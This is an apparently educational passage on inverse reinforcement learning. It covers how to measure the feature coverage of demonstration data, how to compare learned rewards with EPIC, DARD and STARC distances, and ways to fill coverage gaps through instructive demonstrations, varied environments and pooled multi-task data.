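### Measuring how widely the features vary

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, an algorithm can estimate a feature's weight only if that feature varies in the data. The features' covariance matrix shows how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Inverting the matrix turns small variances into large numbers, so the trace of the inverse (the sum of its diagonal entries) is large if the data hardly vary in some direction.

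Suppose two features vary independently, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The inverse of their covariance matrix has diagonal entries of 1 and 100, so its trace is 101, and 99 per cent of that comes from the second feature. For 1,000 one-step choices by a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1, the Fisher information gives typical errors of 0.03 for the first weight and 0.32 for the second. The sum of the squared errors is 0.101. Another 1,000 choices of the same kind would halve this sum. Adding instead ten choices in which only the second feature varies, with a variance of 1, would reduce it almost as much, to 0.051.

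Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Exploration*, turn the trace into a coverage score for a set of visited states:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{tr}\big((\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1}\big)}, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_i \phi(s_i)\,\phi(s_i)^\top$$

The small constant λ keeps the score defined when a feature never varies. If each state has its own feature, Λ counts the visits to each state. With λ close to 0, 100 visits to each of two states give a score of 50, while 199 visits to one and 1 to the other give about 1. Wagenmaker and colleagues use the score to train robots to explore, not to check rewards, but it comes from the statistical theory of experiment design, where the same trace measures estimation error.

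The trace also increases when features are confounded. Two features that each have a variance of 1 look well covered separately, but if their correlation is 0.99, the trace is 100.5, because one feature hardly varies without the other in the data. If large boxes are always red, the correlation is 1 and the trace is infinite.

A low trace does not guarantee an accurate reward, because features can vary without the demonstrator having chosen them. Rain, for example, varies between recorded drives, but drivers do not choose the weather, so their behaviour may not reveal how much they dislike rain. The engineer should therefore measure variation among the options open to the demonstrator in the same state. Even then, a demonstrator who chooses at random produces plenty of variation but reveals nothing about the reward. The trace also depends on the units of each feature and does not show whether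 a feature is missing from the list.

The learner's likely behaviour determines which gaps matter. In the two-feature example, the large error in the second weight doesn't affect the learner's choices if all its options have the same value of the second feature. Wagenmaker and colleagues also define a version of the score that leaves out directions the demonstrators hardly covered. Leaving them out keeps a robot's exploration close to sensible behaviour, but in a reward check it would hide the gaps the engineer is looking for.

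### Quality and disagreement

Demonstrations can cover the features well even if they are all competent, so the engineer should also check how much their quality varies. The engineer can't calculate the returns without the true reward, but people's ratings, success rates or the demonstrators' experience may be adequate substitutes. The factory-scheduling data showed that the spread in quality matters as well as the average. However, a wide spread does not guarantee good feature coverage. If half the trips take the road and half stay put, the true returns vary between 0 and 1, but no trip crosses grass or ice.

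Another check is to train several rewards separately and compare them. The comparison has to ignore scaling and shaping, as the EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues does. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so for two learned rewards R̂₁ and R̂₂ and the true reward R,

$$D(\hat R_1, \hat R_2) \le D(\hat R_1, R) + D(R, \hat R_2).$$

If the two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, at least one of them is off from the true reward by at least 0.2. A gap between them therefore proves that at least one is inaccurate, even though nobody knows the true reward.

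Agreement among learned rewards proves much less than disagreement, because rewards learned from the same data are likely to share errors. In the two-room example, where one of five networks gives an outside cell 12 and the others give it 0, the engineer can spot the problem from the standard deviation of 4.8. If all five networks give the cell 12, the standard deviation is 0 and the check misses the error. Similarly, if the larger box is always red in the data, all the networks may learn to reward red. If the demonstrators' environment contains no ice, several runs of maximum-entropy IRL that start with an ice weight of 0 will all leave it at 0, which treats ice as harmless. Starting each run with a different ice weight would expose this gap.

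Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models that use different techniques or data, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be correct. This argument is stronger if the models have different data and assumptions, since two hundred networks trained on the same drives may be no better evidence than five.

### Comparing the learned reward with the true one

Where the true reward is known, researchers can measure a learned reward's distance from it without training a policy. The standard form that EPIC uses to remove shaping is

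$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from chosen distributions. Shaping that lowers the reward for leaving state s lowers R(s, a, s′) and R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels the shaping. The remaining terms cancel the shaping for the next state and any constant. The distance between the two standard forms is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation over a chosen distribution of transitions.

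The choice of trips can determine the result of the comparison. In the four-route example, the weights (1, −2, 0) wrongly treat ice as harmless, and a learner trained on them has a regret of 4. Because each trip is a single choice, shaping has no effect, and the distance depends only on which trips the engineer uses for the comparison.

| Trips used for the comparison | Trips over ice | Correlation | EPIC distance |
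|---|---|---|---|
| Road, grass shortcut and staying put only | None | 1 | 0 |
| Driver with β = 3 | 1 in 170,000 | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| Driver with β = 1 | 1 in 88 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| All four options equally often | 1 in 4 | −0.56 | 0.88 |

The reward and the resulting regret are the same in every row. Mirage, the faulty maze reward, passed two of its three comparisons for the same reason. The choice of distribution mattered less for the rewards that Gleave and colleagues had learned from data for that maze. Their distances changed by less than a factor of two across the three distributions, and their order stayed the same. An error confined to a rarely visited place is much easier to miss than one spread across the task.

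The distances also predicted how well the rewards would work after the maze changed. When Gleave and colleagues moved its wall, new learners trained on the reward from preference comparisons earned −5.0, while those trained on the two rewards from demonstrations earned −22.7 and −29.0.

EPIC's standard form creates another coverage problem, because it combines states with next states that may be impossible to reach from them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward has no data about such a transition, so its value there may be arbitrary and can distort the distance. Their alternative, DARD, draws the next states from a model of the environment instead:

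$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here S′ follows from s, and S″ follows from s′. The last term still pairs S′ with S″, which may not follow from it, but the two states are usually close together. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did. DARD is less suitable if the dynamics may change, because transitions that are impossible now may become possible later.

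To calculate a STARC distance, researchers can choose any policy π, work out its value function V and replace each reward by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big].$$

STARC distances compare reward functions after removing shaping and any shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes, then dividing by the size of the result to remove scale. Skalse and colleagues proved that these distances give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. The lower bound means that a large distance guarantees that some choice of policy would go badly. Any other distance that gives both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues also point out that DARD was published without a regret bound.

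STARC distances use a norm, a measure of size that is zero only when every entry is zero, so a real difference between two rewards always gives a distance above zero. But a norm can still give ice very little weight, which leaves the guarantee true but loose, much as a large concentrability coefficient makes a regret bound loose.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) instead compares how the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories, because training policies in its environments would take too many resources. Its other reason is that testing a policy reveals only the trajectories that the learned reward ranks highest, but a learner will seek out those trajectories. Policies trained on Tien and colleagues' rewards failed even though the rewards ranked over 90 per cent of new pairs correctly, so the ranked set has to include the kind of behaviour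 that optimisation produces. A relearning test produces such behaviour, though Wulfe and colleagues warn that running an untested policy can be dangerous in areas such as driving and healthcare.

When only people can judge the outcomes, researchers can fit a proxy reward to a large set of human judgements and use it in place of the true reward. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is 0.10 from the proxy, then by the triangle inequality the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest this for benchmarks, where many later comparisons can reuse the same judgements. The proxy needs broad coverage too, or it may have the same gaps as the rewards it is meant to test.

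### Demonstrations that teach

One way to fill a gap is to ask a skilled demonstrator to teach the task instead of just performing it well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching as a game in which a person and a robot both earn the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person acts first, and the robot then acts alone using what it has learned.

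In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person can make two items in total, while the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that staples are better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the immediate reward drops to 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 during the demonstration, and the robot's items are worth 4.1 more.

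For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues choose the demonstration τ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

Here θ is the vector of true weights, φ(τ) the demonstration's feature totals, and φ_θ the totals the robot would expect from a person with those weights. The constant η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be understood.

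They tested this on a simulated grid with several areas of high and low reward. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where that area was but little else. An instructive demonstrator also visited the second-best area. The robot inferred the reward by maximum-entropy IRL. It then started from a random position, so it often needed to know about more than the best area. Over 500 sets of reward weights, with either 3 or 10 features, instructive demonstrations gave lower regret and more accurate rewards than expert ones. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed the demonstrator had intermediate skill, for much the same reasons that choices made with an intermediate β are the most informative.

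These teachers were programs that knew the true weights and how the robot would interpret each trajectory. A person would need similar knowledge. Suppose a skilled driver knows that the algorithm assumes β = 1. To teach it the four routes, the driver could take the road 62 times, stay put 23 times, take the grass shortcut 14 times and take the ice shortcut once. Dividing each count by the count for staying put and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.99, 0, −0.50 and −3.14, which are close to the true returns. The driver would have to know those returns in advance and drive over the ice deliberately.

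### Changing the environment

A demonstrator who always behaves well can reveal more about the reward if the environment changes. In the driving example, the engineer could close the road before the demonstration. An optimal driver would then stay put, which implies that the grass weight is at most −1.5 times the progress weight and the ice weight is at most −2 times the progress weight. This one demonstration rules out the weights (1, −4, −1.2), which thousands of trips on the open road could not do, and it doesn't require anyone to drive on the ice.

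Finding the size of the penalty takes more variation. Suppose the road is open and the progress weight is fixed at 1. If an optimal driver refuses an ice route with progress of 5.9, the ice weight is at most −4.9. If the driver accepts when the progress rises to 6.1, the weight is at least −5.1. Each trip can halve the range of possible weights, so a range of 10 shrinks to less than 0.1 after seven trips. But the driver actually crosses the ice on some of these trips, and the engineer would need many repetitions with a less precise driver. When two options differ by 0.1, a driver with β = 3 picks the better one only 57 per cent of the time.

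*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a setting in which the learner's own actions change the environment that the expert responds to. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that more than one environment can be necessary, because even unlimited feedback in a single environment may leave the reward ambiguous. Feedback constrains the reward weights only through differences between trajectories that are possible in that environment. For example, if every shortcut in a town crosses equal amounts of grass and ice, data from that town cannot separate the weights for grass and ice, but adding data from a second town with a shortcut over grass alone can.

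HSCOT lists all the constraints on the reward weights that the available environments could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints, then chooses feedback within the selected environments in the same way. The feedback can be demonstrations, comparisons, corrections to a robot's trajectory or emergency stops. In the paper's example, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most when there were only five pieces of feedback, because each demonstration implies that many alternatives are no better. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the weights most, because they can also rank the bad options against one another.

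Larian and colleagues generated 50 layouts of a small grid and 50 of a grid with lava, and held out ten of each for testing. They compared HSCOT with randomly chosen feedback, using the same number of queries and averaging over ten runs. Rewards learned with HSCOT had zero regret on the held-out layouts of the plain grid and almost none on those with lava. Random selection left substantially more regret on the plain grid and some on the lava grid. HSCOT also covered every constraint it had listed, but regret on the held-out layouts is the better test because HSCOT directly optimises coverage.

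HSCOT's benefit came from which layouts and feedback it chose, not simply from using more environments. With demonstrations, it used an average of 4.3 layouts of the plain grid and 5.5 of the lava grid, fewer than the 5.2 and 7.1 used by random selection. In the lava grid, randomly chosen emergency stops worked better than randomly chosen comparisons, because people stop the robot just before it enters lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

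HSCOT needs a teacher who already knows the true reward and the dynamics of every training environment, and it assumes error-free feedback. The new layouts came from the same generator as the training layouts. An engineer who doesn't know the true reward could still look for environments that separate features or block the usual route, but would have no guarantee of finding the best ones.

### Pooling data from different tasks

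One group of demonstrators may visit states that another group, with different goals, never reaches. So far the demonstrators have shared one true reward. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption and infer a separate reward for each task from behaviour in a shared environment. In one of their examples, a city planner wants to predict what commuters will do when a train line closes, and the commuters care to different degrees about speed, cost and crowding.

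The method assumes that a few shared patterns explain everyone's choices. For each state and action, it models the log-odds of choosing that action over a reference action as a weighted sum of the patterns, with separate weights for each task. Suppose a commuter's choices on trains give her weights of 2 and −1 on two patterns, and other commuters' choices give the patterns values of 0.5 and 1 for taking a particular bus. Her predicted log-odds are 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0, so she would take the bus half the time, even though no recording includes her making that choice. The method then converts the choice probabilities into rewards in much the same way as GenPQR, but runs the computationally intensive step once per pattern instead of once per task.

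Tran and colleagues tested the method in simulations of four connected rooms, a motorway and a recommendation system whose users tire of repeated topics. They measured the correlation between learned and true rewards separately for states in a task's own data and states found only in other tasks' data. The table shows the correlation for the second group of states, with 128 tasks and 500 recorded decisions per task.

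| Method | Motorway | Four rooms | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared patterns | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| GenPQR, each task separately | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Tasks sorted into four groups | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Treating all the tasks as one increased coverage but did poorly because it ignored the differences between people. On the motorway, learning each task separately did nearly as well as learning shared patterns once each task had 10,000 decisions. It did not in the other two environments, where more data from the same task still left large gaps.

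The researchers also tested whether the direction of coverage matters more than the amount. For selected states, they deleted observations from the tasks that contributed most to one direction in the space of preferences, and for comparison states they deleted the same number without targeting a direction. Errors in the targeted direction grew steadily with the number of deletions, and the extra error relative to the comparison states was concentrated in that direction. The two-feature example is similar, since ten observations of the right kind helped almost as much as a thousand ordinary ones.

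In the recommendation system, Tran and colleagues then made each user's favourite genre harder to find, so that the best behaviour led into unfamiliar states. For two methods that learn each task separately, returns fell by about 17 percentage points for every additional 10 per cent of time spent in states missing from a task's own data. Returns stayed roughly level when patterns were shared across tasks.

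The method cannot fill a gap that all the tasks share. The people who visit a state must also differ enough to reveal every relevant preference there. If everyone on the night bus cares only about cost, their choices cannot show how much a commuter who hates crowds would dislike riding it. All the tests used simulated behaviour, and the assumption of shared patterns may fit real people less well.

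### Choosing between the methods

Adding weaker demonstrators requires no special teacher or environment, but they make real mistakes, and the algorithm needs some information about their skill. The alternatives have different drawbacks.

| Method | Main cost | Danger while collecting data | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker demonstrators | Many recordings, because serious mistakes are rare | Demonstrators make those mistakes | Each demonstrator's β, or a limit on their shortfall |
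| Instructive demonstrations | A skilled teacher's time | The teacher may have to do harmful things on purpose | The true reward and how the algorithm interprets behaviour |
| Varied environments | Finding or building the environments | Low if the demonstrators still act well | Which changes would separate the possible rewards |
| Pooled tasks | Data from many related tasks | None beyond the original recordings | Which task each recording belongs to, and that the tasks share a structure |

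If the likely change is a closed road, demonstrations with the road closed are the easiest remedy. They show directly that staying put is better than crossing the ice, without anyone having to cross it. Weaker drivers' crossings are more useful if the learner may later find a much faster route over the ice, because the size of the penalty for crossing ice then matters.

A simulator removes the physical danger from all four methods, but drivers may take more risks when a crash can't hurt them. The algorithm could then wrongly infer that they are indifferent to real crashes. Comparisons avoid both problems because people can judge two recorded or imagined trips without taking either, but they have to know enough about ice to judge correctly.
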